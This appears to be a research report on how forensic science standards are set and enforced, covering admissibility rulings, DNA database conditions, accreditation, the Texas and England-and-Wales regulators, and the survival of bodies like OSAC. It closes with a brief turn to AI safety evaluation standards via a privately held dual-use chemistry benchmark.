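Under the Daubert test, a judge screening expert evidence may consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether researchers have published it after peer review, its error rate, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant scientific community accepts it. The judge need not apply every factor or weigh them equally. In 1999, the Supreme Court held in *Kumho Tire* that judges must also screen expert evidence based on technical or other specialised knowledge. This weakens the prosecutors' claim that their methods deserve an easier test because they are not wholly scientific.

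A published standard can help get weak evidence admitted, as critics of the bloodstain validation standard warned. A field can also satisfy other admissibility factors without showing that its method works, because practitioners can publish in their own journals and testify that their colleagues accept the method. A judge who follows PCAST would treat the standard as a reason to ask for the test results.

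Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which governs expert testimony, changed on 1 December 2023. It now states that the side offering an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements. Some judges had been leaving doubts about reliability for the jury to settle. The expert's opinion must also reflect a reliable application of the method, so a judge can object to a conclusion that goes further than the method allows. The official note to the amendment says that forensic experts should avoid claiming absolute certainty if their method is subjective, and that judges should get an estimate of the error rate where possible.

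The amendment clarified the judge's duty without creating a new test. It applies only in federal courts, while state courts follow their own rules.

### What judges have done

Courts have sometimes forced a field to improve. In 1989 a New York court refused to admit DNA evidence because the laboratory's methods were unreliable. According to PCAST, scientists inside and outside forensic work then worked together to develop reliable methods, and DNA analysis of single-source samples became the "gold standard" of forensic science.

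In August 2016 another New York judge excluded DNA evidence in a murder case. Two computer programs had disagreed about whether the defendant's DNA made up about 1 per cent of a sample. The judge ruled that the method had not been validated enough, and the defendant was later acquitted. PCAST afterwards met the developers of both programs. One agreed that such software needed testing on different kinds of mixtures. The other said testing was unnecessary because it was mathematically impossible for his program to implicate an innocent person. PCAST was not persuaded, because the program depended on assumptions about DNA that could be wrong.

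Judges have been more cautious about excluding older methods. Koehler wrote in 2018 that trial courts still routinely admitted bite mark evidence, often because other courts had done so. He also doubted that any court had given jurors the firearms error rate that PCAST wanted them to hear. In 2020 a federal appeals court upheld the use of firearms testimony in *United States v. Brown*, even though the defence relied on PCAST's criticisms.

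The best-known ruling the other way came from Maryland. A jury had convicted Kobina Abruquah of murder in 2013 after a firearms examiner testified, without qualification, that bullets from the scene had come from a gun Abruquah had acknowledged was his. In June 2023 the state's highest court reversed the conviction 4–3 in *Kobina Ebo Abruquah v. State of Maryland*, with Chief Justice Matthew Fader writing for the majority (Fader, 2023). According to Justia's *Abruquah v. State* (2023), the court held that the trial judge should not have allowed the unqualified opinion, and that the error was serious enough to require a new trial.

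The court did not ban firearms evidence. Newsday's *Maryland's highest court limits use of ballistics evidence at trials* reported that the majority accepted firearms identification as generally reliable and able to help a jury, but objected to an examiner naming one gun as the source without qualifying the claim.

The Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners (AFTE) disagreed with the ruling and complained that the court's guidance on what counted as "unqualified" testimony was vague. Maryland courts have since had to decide what the term covers. In August 2025, a state appeals court approved testimony that a single unknown gun "could not be excluded" as the source of evidence from two crime scenes, Mealey's reported in *Maryland Firearms Examiner's Testimony Is Admissible Under Abruquah, Court Says* (2025).

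These rulings do not show how often judges exclude or limit such evidence, and neither does the Justice Department's 2021 statement that "several courts" had recently cited PCAST when limiting firearms testimony. A count of written rulings would miss the trials in which the defence never challenged the examiner.

Limiting an examiner's words can also make testimony ambiguous. An examiner who is sure of a match may now have to say that the gun "could not be excluded". That is also true of an inconclusive result, which in Guyll and colleagues' study was evidence of a different gun. Jurors cannot tell which result the examiner reached unless the examiner also explains it and gives the error rates.

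## Which forensic standards became binding?

A few bodies can make a laboratory follow a standard in all its work because they control something the laboratory needs. A judge who limits what a firearms examiner may tell a jury, by contrast, rules only for that trial. Most of the American bodies with this broader power predate the 2009 report, although the one in Texas gained its strongest powers later.

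### The FBI's DNA standards

The FBI runs the national DNA database, which laboratories use to compare crime scene profiles with those of convicted offenders and with one another. In 1994 Congress attached quality conditions to its use. Under the U.S. Code's *Crime Control and Law Enforcement* title, the database may include only profiles produced under published standards at least as strict as the FBI's. The laboratory must be accredited and must show that it complies with the FBI's standards in an outside audit at least every two years. A laboratory that doesn't meet the conditions can lose access. Since 2017 the law has also let police agencies contribute profiles from FBI-approved automated machines.

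Congress could set these terms without giving orders to county laboratories, because a county can choose not to use the database. But a laboratory that opts out cannot check a crime-scene profile against offenders nationwide, which is one of the main reasons for producing the profile. OSAC cannot withhold a comparable benefit from a laboratory that ignores its Registry.

The original condition required laboratories and their analysts to take outside proficiency tests. In October 2004 Congress replaced it with accreditation and audits, and gave laboratories two years to become accredited.

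Congress also decided who would write the first standards. The 1994 version of the U.S. Code's *Quality assurance and proficiency testing standards* required the FBI's director to appoint an advisory board from people nominated by the head of the National Academy of Sciences and by crime laboratory directors' societies. The board had to include molecular and population geneticists with no ties to a forensic laboratory. Nobel Prize winner Joshua Lederberg chaired it, according to the training course *Principles of Forensic DNA for Officers of the Court*.

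The FBI issued the board's standards for casework laboratories in October 1998 and those for laboratories that process offenders' samples in April 1999. When the board's term expired, the DNA working group became responsible for recommending revisions, according to the FBI's web page *Quality Assurance*. The law had guaranteed outside geneticists seats on the board but not on the working group. Practitioners thus took over recommending changes to legally binding standards that outsiders had helped to write.

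In 2015, an accreditor enforced the FBI's standards at Washington, DC's new crime laboratory. Federal prosecutors had found numerous errors in the laboratory's DNA analyses, and Mayor Muriel Bowser ordered an audit. According to Alexander (2015), in *National Accreditation Board Suspends All DNA Testing at D.C. Crime Lab*, the auditors found that the laboratory's practices did not comply with the standards. The accreditor told it to stop all DNA casework at once, revalidate its test procedures and write new guidelines for interpreting results. FOX 5's *DNA testing at DC forensics lab suspended* reported that one of two audits released that week described the staff as "not competent".

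The accreditor, not the FBI, gave that order. The FBI relies heavily on other organisations to check laboratories. In 2001, after an audit covering eight laboratories, the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General concluded that the FBI needed to improve its oversight of laboratories' compliance.

A laboratory can also avoid the FBI's conditions if it has another database to search. Rapid DNA machines turn a swab into a profile without human intervention. The FBI used to keep crime-scene profiles from these machines out of the national database. At least seven states, including Arizona and Pennsylvania, therefore set up programmes to search these profiles against their own databases, according to Forensic Magazine's *Rapid DNA Evidence Coming to CODIS*. The FBI's revised standards have admitted these profiles since 1 July 2025. Laboratories must still validate the machines and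 have a qualified analyst review the results, as Criminal Legal News' *FBI approves Rapid DNA workflow for CODIS* notes.

The biggest limit is that this applies only to DNA. No national database gives the FBI similar power over bite mark or handwriting examiners, whose methods needed more attention than DNA analysis did.

### What accreditors check

The DNA system relies largely on accreditation to apply its standards in practice. Two private bodies, the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) and the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation, accredit crime laboratories in the United States. They can assess a laboratory against several standards at once. For example, ANAB's *Scope of Accreditation* for a DNA laboratory in Fort Worth lists both ISO/IEC 17025 and the FBI's standards.

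Matt Gantley, who runs the British accreditor UKAS, described a typical assessment in the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025). The laboratory first submits documents to show that it meets the standard. Assessors then examine its procedures, on site and partly remotely, and check whether staff follow them. The laboratory must correct any failings they list before it is accredited. Assessors then return every year and reassess the whole system every fourth year. A complaint or a tip from a whistleblower can prompt an unannounced visit.

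UKAS has no shareholders and does not distribute profits, but it depends for income on the organisations it accredits, whose fees pay for this work.

An assessor can check for mistakes like one made at Key Forensic Services, an English company that tests drivers' blood for drugs. Between June and September 2024, the company used the same batch of reference material to calibrate its instruments and to make the control samples that test the calibration. If the batch had been too strong or too weak, the instruments and the controls would have been wrong by the same amount, and the check would have passed. UKAS required laboratories to use separate sources where possible. An independent review found that the mistake had not invalidated any results, according to the Forensic Science Regulator's *Annual Report 25 July 2024* (2026).

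An assessor can find a lapse like that by comparing the laboratory's records with a written rule. Judging whether a method works is much harder if the field has no adequate rule for testing it. ISO/IEC 17025 is too general to specify how many bullets a firearms study needs, so assessors have to rely on the discipline's own standards. Critics say the first bloodstain validation standard did not specify a sample size.

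Accredited laboratories also make serious errors with methods that do work. Gary Pugh, the Forensic Science Regulator for England and Wales until July 2025, told the Lords committee about probably the largest quality failure of his time in office. It concerned another drug-driving investigation and led the authorities to rescind 1,700 prosecutions. The company responsible was fully accredited, appeared to comply with the regulator's code, and had reported the problem itself.

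ANAB suspended the Washington laboratory's accreditation on 2 April 2021. The suspension covered DNA, fingerprints and digital evidence as well as firearms, according to WTOP's *Embattled DC crime lab has accreditation suspended* (2021). The laboratory was already under investigation for its handling of a ballistics error in a murder case. In both 2015 and 2021, the accreditor acted after errors in particular cases came to light. This is only one laboratory's history, but it suggests that regular visits are a poor way to find errors in casework. Prosecutors, defence experts and other laboratories that look at the same evidence are the most likely to notice them.

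A DNA laboratory that loses its accreditation no longer qualifies to put profiles in the national database, but a fingerprint unit that loses accreditation in a state that doesn't require it may face no consequence beyond some lost credibility.

### Texas

Accreditation carries more consequences in Texas than in most states. The legislature created the Texas Forensic Science Commission in 2005 to investigate negligence and misconduct in crime laboratories. The legislature's 2015 law, *An Act relating to the Texas Forensic Science Commission*, gave the commission power over accreditation and analysts' licences. The Department of Public Safety had previously handled accreditation while running its own crime laboratories.

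Texas criminal courts generally cannot admit an analysis from a crime laboratory that lacked accreditation when it did the work. Since 2019, analysts in the disciplines that require accreditation have also needed a personal licence. The state commission can reprimand analysts or suspend, revoke or refuse to renew their licences. An analyst who contests a disciplinary action gets a hearing before an administrative law judge. The 2015 law also allows the commission to "validate or approve" particular forensic methods as part of accreditation, a power that neither OSAC nor the national commission had.

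The governor appoints the commission's nine members. One is a prosecutor and one a defence lawyer, each chosen from a list drawn up by their professional association. Two are forensic science experts, and five come from named Texas universities. The law gave laboratory staff seven of the nine seats on the committee that advises on licensing, but the commission makes the decisions. The commission is not completely separate from the laboratories, because one of the university seats goes to a director of a DNA programme whose own laboratory needs accreditation.

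Laboratories must report their own professional negligence or misconduct to the Texas Forensic Science Commission. By 30 November 2025 the commission had received 416 of these self-disclosures and 409 complaints from others, including prisoners, lawyers and former employees, according to its *Fourteenth Annual Report* (2025). Seventy-six of the 825 disclosures and complaints had arrived in the previous twelve months.

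The commission completed four investigations in that period. In one, a drug analyst at a state laboratory in Weslaco had deliberately altered a form that belonged in the case file, either to avoid reporting a quality problem or to avoid extra work. In another, a Harris County laboratory reported that a toxicology analyst had added drug analysis to a certificate after her quality manager signed it, then used the certificate to renew her licence in both fields. Both are allegations of dishonesty, which an investigator can often settle from documents without deciding whether the science is sound.

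The commission has also used investigations to change methods. After it examined firearms evidence in the case of Nanon Williams, it set up a working group of firearms examiners, lawyers and statisticians. The group has approved policies for blind verification in all the laboratories, in which a second examiner checks a comparison without knowing the first examiner's conclusion. It is also preparing tables to help lawyers understand how reliability varies with the quality of the evidence. NIST has helped it build a statistical tool for collecting the data.

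The Texas Forensic Science Commission encourages laboratories to adopt standards from the OSAC Registry and lists those that do in a public database. It reports that more laboratories have adopted them in Texas than in any other state. Adoption remains voluntary, but a Registry standard could still matter in an investigation. In a June 2026 report, the commission defined negligence to include cases where an analyst or laboratory "should have been but was not aware of an accepted standard of practice" (Texas Forensic Science Commission, 2026). If the commission came to regard a Registry standard as accepted practice, it could find an analyst or laboratory negligent for not knowing about it.

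Texas's mandatory rules have large gaps. Licensing is voluntary for examiners in fingerprint comparison, document examination and digital evidence. The Mayfield error was a fingerprint misidentification, so an examiner who made it in Texas today would not have needed a licence. The commission must also dismiss complaints about autopsies conducted by medical examiners.

Bite mark comparison was also outside the accreditation system. In such disciplines the commission can publish observations and recommendations, but state law bars it from finding that anyone was negligent. It still took up a complaint from the Innocence Project about Steven Chaney's case, in which a 1987 murder conviction had rested partly on dentists' testimony. In 2016 it recommended that Texas courts stop admitting bite mark comparisons until research supported them. The recommendation was an unusually blunt judgement on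 a whole method and came several years before NIST's review, but it did not bind any judge.

All of this costs little by the standards of a state government. The commission had seven full-time employees in November 2025. Its budget for the 2025 financial year was about $554,000 from the state plus $162,000 in licence fees and money carried over. More money from the legislature raised the budget to just over $1 million for the 2026 financial year. The commission relies on the governor to fill its seats, and five of the nine members were serving past the end of their terms.

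### New York

New York has had a Commission on Forensic Science since 1994. State and local government laboratories need its accreditation, which it can suspend or revoke. But the commission relied heavily on a private accreditor's assessments. In February 2011 Nassau County closed its police laboratory, which the accreditor had put on probation. Later that year the state's inspector general criticised the commission for weak oversight. The commission had enough legal power but had not used it to find out what was happening in the laboratory.

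The 1994 law also exempts fingerprint examination by police agencies, so New York and Texas both left out one of the oldest and most widely used comparison methods. Fingerprint units are common in police departments that have no other laboratory, so compulsory accreditation would have covered many small organisations that had never dealt with an assessor. Whatever the legislators' reasons, the exemptions made both systems easier to run but less useful.

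### The Justice Department's rules for testimony

The federal government can order its own examiners to follow a rule without a new law. In February 2018 the Justice Department adopted its first *Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports*, for fingerprints, and it later wrote similar documents for other disciplines. They list and define the conclusions that the department's examiners may give, and they forbid certain claims. A fingerprint examiner may not say that a method has a zero error rate, that a conclusion is 100 per cent certain, or that a print came from one person "to the exclusion of all others".

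These rules would have stopped the FBI from repeating some of its worst claims about fingerprints, but they still let an examiner report a "source identification" without giving jurors an error rate. An examiner who follows the rules can therefore leave the jury with little idea of how often such identifications are wrong.

The rules apply to examiners at the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the Justice Department's other agencies. The department wrote them as internal policy that creates no legal rights, so defendants cannot enforce them. They do not apply to state and local laboratories, and a later Attorney General could withdraw them.

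### The regulator for England and Wales

England and Wales went further than any American state by giving one official, the Forensic Science Regulator, a legally enforceable code for almost every kind of forensic work. The Regulator previously had no statutory powers, and its code was voluntary. Parliament passed the Forensic Science Regulator Act in 2021, and the first statutory code took effect in October 2023, along with the power to issue compliance notices. Version 2 of the code replaced the first on 2 October 2025.

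The code defines 51 forensic activities. It applied to 34 of them at first and has applied to 36 since October 2025. Both Houses of Parliament must approve each version. Police and other law enforcement bodies have substantial input into the drafting but do not vote on the result. They accounted for 64 of the 96 respondents to the main consultation on version 2.

One of the two ways the code has force is through the courts. Providers must declare whether they comply, and any that do not must explain what they have done to reduce the risk. The code is admissible in criminal proceedings, so a defence lawyer can use a breach to challenge the evidence. Pugh told the Lords committee in December 2025 that there had been relatively few challenges so far, partly because of court backlogs.

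The regulator can also act directly, but only against a substantial risk to investigations or the course of justice. A breach of the code is not enough by itself. Section 5 of the Act lets the regulator demand information, and section 6 lets it issue a compliance notice, which can require a provider to fix a problem or stop the work. Tying enforcement to risk makes sense, given that an accredited company's failure led to the loss of 1,700 prosecutions. But it leaves more room for dispute than a simple rule would.

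In October 2023, the month the code took effect, the regulator learned that examiners had done poorly in tests of estimating a vehicle's speed from video footage. The code required accreditation for this work, but no organisation had it. The investigation grew to cover 48 police and commercial organisations. When the regulator wrote to them about the risks, 15 police organisations immediately stopped the work, and the regulator told those that had stopped to review their past cases. Some of the work moved to other forces and private companies, so the regulator had to extend the investigation to them. The regulator used section 5 to get information but did not issue a compliance notice.

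Even the routine collection of security camera footage improved once the regulator could enforce the rules. Police chiefs had agreed a framework for training officers to collect it, and the code made that framework compulsory. The first survey found very low compliance, and forces' answers showed that they did not understand their own framework. Pugh, the regulator, then made clear that his enforcement powers applied. He told the Lords committee that more than 70,000 officers now met the framework's requirements. In the regulator's surveys, compliance rose from below 25 per cent in 2023 to between 50 and 74 per cent in 2025, though the method of calculation changed between the two.

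Finding out whom to regulate took a lot of work. Pugh said that when he arrived in 2021, nobody had a list of the organisations doing forensic work. Police digital units that answered his first survey mentioned colleagues elsewhere in their forces who were ignoring the code. He then asked each organisation to account for everyone who did such work, and measured compliance fell because he could see more of the non-compliance. The American commission had asked for a similar survey in 2014 but never saw the results.

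In the 2025 survey, compliance was at least 75 per cent in 19 of the 33 activities measured. It was above 90 per cent for DNA analysis and fingerprint comparison, but only 40 per cent for crime-scene examination and 33 per cent for extracting data from phones, computers and other storage devices. These estimates come mainly from providers' own answers, and only 80 of the 136 organisations registered on the survey platform responded.

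It is also unclear how much of the compliance the new law caused. Pugh thought the code had changed providers' outlook and that those who had ignored earlier standards were starting to take notice. Gantley reported that the number of accredited forensic organisations had risen from 71 in 2020 to 92 in 2025, but the share of them that complied with the code had barely changed, from 68 to 67 per cent. DNA and fingerprint laboratories had worked under accreditation for years, so their high scores may be due more to that than to the Act.

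Version 2 of the code temporarily removed the accreditation requirement for crime scene examination and set a new deadline of April 2027. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Changes to Compliance requirements for FSA-INC 100 Incident Scene Examination* (2026) explains that the regulator suspended that deadline in June 2026 because many organisations needed more time. By 6 April 2027, organisations must instead have a system for ensuring that staff are competent at core tasks, such as recovering fingerprints and DNA. Rules on contamination and note-taking follow in October 2027. Until an organisation meets the whole code, it must keep declaring that it does not comply.

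This was probably sensible, since courts still need evidence from crime scenes and the police could not have replaced most of their examiners by April. But a binding standard can also weaken this way without anyone repealing it. If most of a field misses a deadline, the regulator has to either move the deadline or stop work that the justice system depends on.

The same difficulty arises with a dominant supplier. Eurofins provides more than 80 per cent of the forensic services that police outsource, and a Lords report of February 2026 warned that the regulator might be unwilling to impose sanctions on it, according to Scottish Legal News' *Collapsing forensic science system is ‘national scandal in the making’*. The regulator's office is also small, with a budget of about £945,000 in 2024–25 and 14 staff by the end of 2025. Marc Bailey, Pugh's successor, told the committee that his powers were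 adequate but that he would like formal inspection powers and penalties that rose with an organisation's size, so that a large company could not ignore them.

In its April 2026 reply to the Lords, the government said the regulator would continue to issue and enforce compliance notices (Miller, 2026, *Rebuilding Forensic Science for Criminal Justice*). Yet in the year to July 2025 the regulator had issued five demands for information and no compliance notices. Fifteen police organisations stopped estimating speeds, which suggests that the threat of a notice can work on its own. It is less certain to work on a company that the courts cannot do without.

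### The binding powers compared

The Justice Department's order appears in the table for comparison, although nobody outside the department can enforce it.

| Body | Power and source | Sanction | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Sets conditions for using the national DNA database, under a 1994 statute | Loss of access | Auditors cited its standards when Washington's laboratory had to stop DNA casework in 2015 |
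| Private accreditors | Assess laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025, by contract; some laws require accreditation | Suspension or withdrawal of accreditation | Suspended Washington's laboratory in 2021 |
| Texas Forensic Science Commission | Investigates, accredits and licenses, under state laws of 2005 and 2015 | Loss of accreditation or licence; courts generally exclude unaccredited laboratories' results | Four final investigative reports in the year to November 2025 |
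| New York Commission on Forensic Science | Accredits government laboratories, under a 1994 state law | Suspension or loss of accreditation | Criticised for weak oversight after Nassau County closed its laboratory in 2011 |
| US Justice Department | Limits its own examiners' testimony, by employer's order | Internal discipline | Rules for fingerprint testimony since 2018, later extended to other fields |
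| Forensic Science Regulator, England and Wales | Enforces a statutory code, under a 2021 Act | Compliance notice; challenge to evidence in court | Five demands for information and no compliance notices in the year to July 2025 |

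## Why did some forensic bodies last and others not?

The National Commission on Forensic Science and OSAC are the closest comparison, because both came out of a partnership that the Justice Department and NIST announced in February 2013. The commission closed after four years, while OSAC is in its thirteenth year and still adding standards to its Registry.

### Two bodies from one agreement

NIST gave forensic practitioners a say in OSAC before setting it up, according to *The National Commission on Forensic Science and the Organization of Scientific Area* (Butler, 2014). Butler worked for NIST and was one of the commission's two vice-chairs. In June 2013 NIST met the chairs of the 21 Scientific Working Groups, then asked for written advice and received 82 submissions, many in favour of giving practitioners the most weight on the committees. When NIST invited applications in April 2014,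 1,313 people applied within a month, about 70 per cent of them from federal, state or local government. The 2009 committee had doubted that practitioners would accept NIST as a leader, but they did, at least on terms that gave them most of the votes.

Membership alone may not explain why OSAC, with its practitioners, outlasted the commission, with its many outsiders, because the two bodies also differed in host, legal form and mandate. The commission belonged to the Department of Justice, which prosecutes cases, while OSAC was run by NIST, a measurement agency. As a NIST programme, OSAC did not need a new charter every two years, as the commission did. The commission advised on policy, including what prosecutors should tell the defence, whereas OSAC dealt in technical documents that laboratories could ignore.

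Any of these differences could explain the outcome, alone or in combination. Separating their effects would require a case such as a commission of practitioners at the Justice Department or a standards body run by outsiders at NIST, but neither existed.

### How OSAC kept its money

The administration that let the commission lapse also tried to shrink OSAC, which the Justice Department had initially funded. The budget request for fiscal year 2018 would have reduced NIST's support for OSAC and ended NIST's central programme of forensic research, according to the American Statistical Association's *Administration Proposes Major Cuts to Forensic Science Research and Reform Programs* (2017). NIST acknowledged in its budget document that the cuts would "significantly slow progress" on the problems identified in 2009.

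A House subcommittee appeared to accept the cuts, but its Senate counterpart set aside $3 million for OSAC, and the final law of March 2018 did the same. The next budget request again proposed a cut, this one of $6.7 million to forensic research at NIST.

OSAC's practitioner majority therefore did not stop the White House from proposing to cut it. The cut may have had nothing to do with forensic standards, since the same request would have reduced NIST's whole budget by about a quarter. Sessions could end the commission by doing nothing, but the White House needed Congress to agree to shrink OSAC, and Congress refused. OSAC had more than 540 members in 49 states at the time, so nearly every senator had constituents on it.

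OSAC's funding rose by about 17 per cent between 2018 and 2026, less than prices did. Congress raised it from $3.3 million to $3.5 million in 2023, according to a budget table from the American Academy of Forensic Sciences, and it was still $3.5 million in 2026.

OSAC's budget is small because its members volunteer their time. If their 100,000 hours a year are worth $50 each, the volunteers and their employers contribute $5 million a year, more than Congress does. Laboratories could therefore cripple OSAC without lobbying anyone, by telling their staff to stop attending.

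### The budget fights of 2025 and 2026

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) proposed a 17 per cent cut to its laboratory programmes and named firearm forensics among the work it would "reduce or eliminate". It also proposed taking $20.7 million from standards coordination and special programmes, the part of the budget that paid for forensic science in 2017.

The Consortium of Forensic Science Organizations (CFSO), which lobbies for crime laboratories and medical examiners, calculated that NIST as a whole would lose 28 per cent. Its *Flash Brief* (2025) called this "extremely troublesome" and said the CFSO had complained to Congress. The advocacy group Law Enforcement Leaders also asked Congress to keep funding NIST's forensic research, in its *Letter to the Appropriations Subcommittees on Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies* (2025).

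In the final 2026 budget, Congress kept funding at the previous year's level for NIST's forensic research ($22 million), OSAC ($3.5 million) and technical merit evaluations ($1.5 million), according to CFSO's *Budget Brief* (2026).

The lobbying may have helped, but Congress also rejected larger cuts that had nothing to do with forensic science. Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026) shows that Congress kept a $175 million manufacturing programme that the administration wanted to abolish, and that NIST's laboratory funding fell by less than 2 per cent. OSAC may have survived because Congress tends to leave existing programmes in place, regardless of who supports them.

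Funding for 2027 is less certain. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* does not list forensic science among the fields whose funding it would protect. The only programme it would expand is artificial intelligence. Gates and Szakal's figures show the budget of NIST's centre for testing AI models rising from $11 million to $28 million, eight times what OSAC gets.

In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Report* (2026) recommended increasing funding for forensic research at NIST to $25 million. Its paragraph on forensic science reserves $2 million for technical merit studies but sets no amount for OSAC. The committee had reserved at least $3.5 million for OSAC a year earlier, so NIST would have more freedom to spend the money on something else. According to CFSO's *FY27 Budget Continuing Resolution* (2026),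 the Senate had not yet introduced any of its own 2027 spending bills when it passed a stopgap bill in August to fund the government until 11 December 2026.

### The statistics centre that NIST stopped funding

NIST dropped the Center for Statistics and Applications in Forensic Evidence (CSAFE), which cost about as much as OSAC. CSAFE is a group of university researchers who develop statistical methods for comparing evidence such as bullets, handwriting and shoeprints. NIST set it up in 2015 with up to $20 million over five years and renewed it in 2020 for up to $20 million more, according to Iowa State University (2020), which hosts the center.

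NIST ended CSAFE's funding on 31 May 2024, a year before the second contract was due to finish. *Federal Budget Cuts Leave Forensic Science Projects Unfinished, Student Researchers Defunded* (Ommen, VanderPlas and Pierson, 2024) puts the loss at $3.9 million a year. CSAFE then had 28 active projects, with more than 80 researchers at 11 institutions. Congress had cut NIST's total budget by 8 per cent that year. But CFSO's *Budget Brief* (2024) reports that the amount for forensic research stayed at $22 million, so the overall cut does not fully explain why CSAFE lost its share.

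Congress had named an amount for OSAC within that total, but CSAFE had weaker protection. In 2017, the Senate committee's report specified $3 million for OSAC, while the American Statistical Association could only infer from the overall total that the committee meant to keep CSAFE. A line in a committee report is weaker than a statute, but an agency that ignores one has to ask the same committee for money the next year.

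CSAFE's membership may also have counted against it. Its co-directors include Karen Kafadar, who criticised OSAC before Congress, and its *Our Team* page lists Barry Scheck, co-founder of the Innocence Project, alongside crime laboratory directors from Houston and Kentucky. An anonymous reader complained under Ommen and colleagues' article that most of the centre's papers were "opinion pieces denigrating forensics". But one such comment is not evidence of NIST's reasons, and crime laboratories in Houston, Miami and Kentucky had helped to test CSAFE's tools. An agency short of money can also cancel a university contract more easily than dismiss its own staff.

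The loss affected OSAC too. In a letter asking Congress to restore the money, the American Statistical Association (2024) pointed out that CSAFE's researchers served on OSAC's committees, and warned that standards might stagnate without advances in statistics. The association also reported that the Justice Department's funding for forensic research had fallen from nearly $30 million in 2015 to $13.6 million in 2024. OSAC can reserve seats for outside scientists, but it has fewer to choose from if nobody funds their forensic research.

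### Do only harmless bodies last?

The Texas legislature gave the state's forensic commission power over accreditation and analysts' licences ten years after creating it, and increased its funding for 2026. This is the best evidence against the cynical explanation that OSAC has lasted because laboratories can ignore it.

The national commission could not compel laboratories to act, yet it still closed, which is also evidence against the cynical explanation that bodies survive by being powerless. But it could still burden its host, because the Attorney General's own prosecutors and laboratories had to carry out any recommendation he accepted. He also decided whether the commission continued. In Texas, the burden falls on laboratories and analysts, while the legislature decides whether the commission continues. A body may be safer if its demands fall on someone other than the people who can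 close it.

Texas is only one state, and its law probably avoids some disputes by keeping licences voluntary for fingerprint examiners. Legislators might have given less support to a body with power over every police fingerprint unit.

### What a statute protects

State law establishes the Texas commission, so no single official can let it expire. The Senate draft of April 2014 would have given the national commission similar protection, but the draft never became law.

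A statute does not guarantee that a body will last or be useful. The FBI's DNA Advisory Board was established by law, but only for a fixed term, and practitioners took over its work when the term ended. The board's standards remained binding after it ended because Congress had given them continuing legal force.

New York's commission also has a statute and still exists, but it oversaw the Nassau County laboratory weakly, so its survival is a poor measure of its success.

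Legislators can also provide less money than a law authorises. In 2022 Congress authorised grants for organisations that publish forensic standards, on condition that the public could read the standards for free. CFSO expected the programme to be worth $2 million, but Congress provided $1.5 million in 2026. None of the statutory bodies described here lost all its funding, so their histories do not show how well a statute would protect a body if legislators wanted to cut off its funding.

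### Comparing the explanations

The table sets out the main differences between the four bodies.

| | National commission | OSAC | CSAFE | Texas commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Two-year charter, renewable | NIST programme | Five-year NIST funding, renewed once | State law |
| Host | Justice Department | NIST | Iowa State University | State of Texas |
| Money | Millions of dollars over four years | $3.5 million a year, named by Congress | $3.9 million a year from NIST | Just over $1 million in 2026 |
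| Members | Mixed, with few state or local examiners | Mostly practitioners | University researchers | Five of nine seats for universities |
| Support from laboratories | Divided | Strong | Several tested its tools | Little direct evidence |
| Power over laboratories | None | None | None | Accreditation and licences |
| Who could end it | Attorney General, by doing nothing | NIST, but against the wishes of Congress | NIST | Legislature |
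| Outcome | Closed in 2017 | Still running | Lost its NIST funding in 2024 | Still running, with more power |

Most simple explanations fail in at least one case. OSAC and CSAFE both relied on NIST, but only one kept its funding, so a supportive host agency is not enough. OSAC has lasted without a founding statute, so a statute is not essential. The Texas Forensic Science Commission has lasted with a majority of university members and real powers over laboratories, so neither of these prevents a body from lasting.

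The row on who could end each body fits the outcome in all four cases. The two bodies that did not last depended on one official or agency, while a legislature gave some protection to the two that survived. The DNA Advisory Board also fits, because it needed new action to continue past its term and did not get it.

That is still weak evidence, because four or five bodies are too few to test this many explanations, especially when several of the differences occur together. With so few cases, anyone who looks long enough will find some feature that separates the bodies that lasted from those that didn't. A body that outlived several unfriendly administrations even though one official could have closed it at any time would count against this explanation.

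### Independence and support

OSAC's position is secure partly because the practitioners it writes standards for also ask Congress to fund it. The member associations of the Consortium of Forensic Science Organizations (CFSO) represent more than 21,000 practitioners, according to Swofford (2024), in *Forensic Science Environmental Scan 2023*. CFSO had worked for several years to expand OSAC and to win the grants for standards organisations. One of its members is the American Academy of Forensic Sciences, whose own standards board publishes many of the documents on the Registry. In 2017 CFSO publicly supported the plan with which Sessions replaced the national commission. Its members evidently did not oppose national standards in principle, but they worked much harder for OSAC, where they had most of the votes.

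Practitioners can also influence OSAC from inside, through the seven representatives of professional associations on its governing board. Since October 2025 these representatives have had a duty to pass on their associations' priorities, as NIST explained when it reorganised OSAC. In August 2026 the board was considering an international standard on how examiners in every discipline should interpret their observations and reach opinions. CFSO told practitioners that "important decisions" were under way and encouraged them to send their views to their association's representative.

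Lobbying of this kind is ordinary, and the people who would have to follow a standard should be able to object to it. But OSAC also relies on these people for volunteers and for help in Congress, and it could lose both if its board approved a standard that most laboratories hated. No one has shown that fear of losing this support has changed a decision. Such an effect would be hard to detect, because a cautious committee might never propose the standard.

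Swofford, who works for NIST, advises forensic standards programmes to keep any one group from having undue influence, to defend good science "even in the face of adversarial viewpoints", and to allow for laboratories' limited resources. The last is much easier than the other two for a programme that depends on the laboratories' goodwill. Texas has less of this problem because its analysts in accredited disciplines must hold and pay for a licence whether or not they like what the commission does.

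## Who sets standards for AI safety evaluation today?

Most bodies that write standards for AI safety evaluation are younger than OSAC, and most also depend on the goodwill of the organisations they advise. Following a single test from its questions to its results shows what they have to standardise.

### One test, from question to result

On 28 October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, published DualChem, a benchmark (a fixed set of questions used to compare models' scores). Scale developed it with the US government's AI testing centre at NIST, and the government chose chemistry as the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

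Scale's test questions are "dual-use", meaning the same knowledge could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, gave the example of asking how to synthesise a protein, since the same process might make a good material or a bad one. Experts put together 600 questions, and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them. Scale kept the questions private because models learn from tests that circulate widely, and a model trained on the questions could score well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure.

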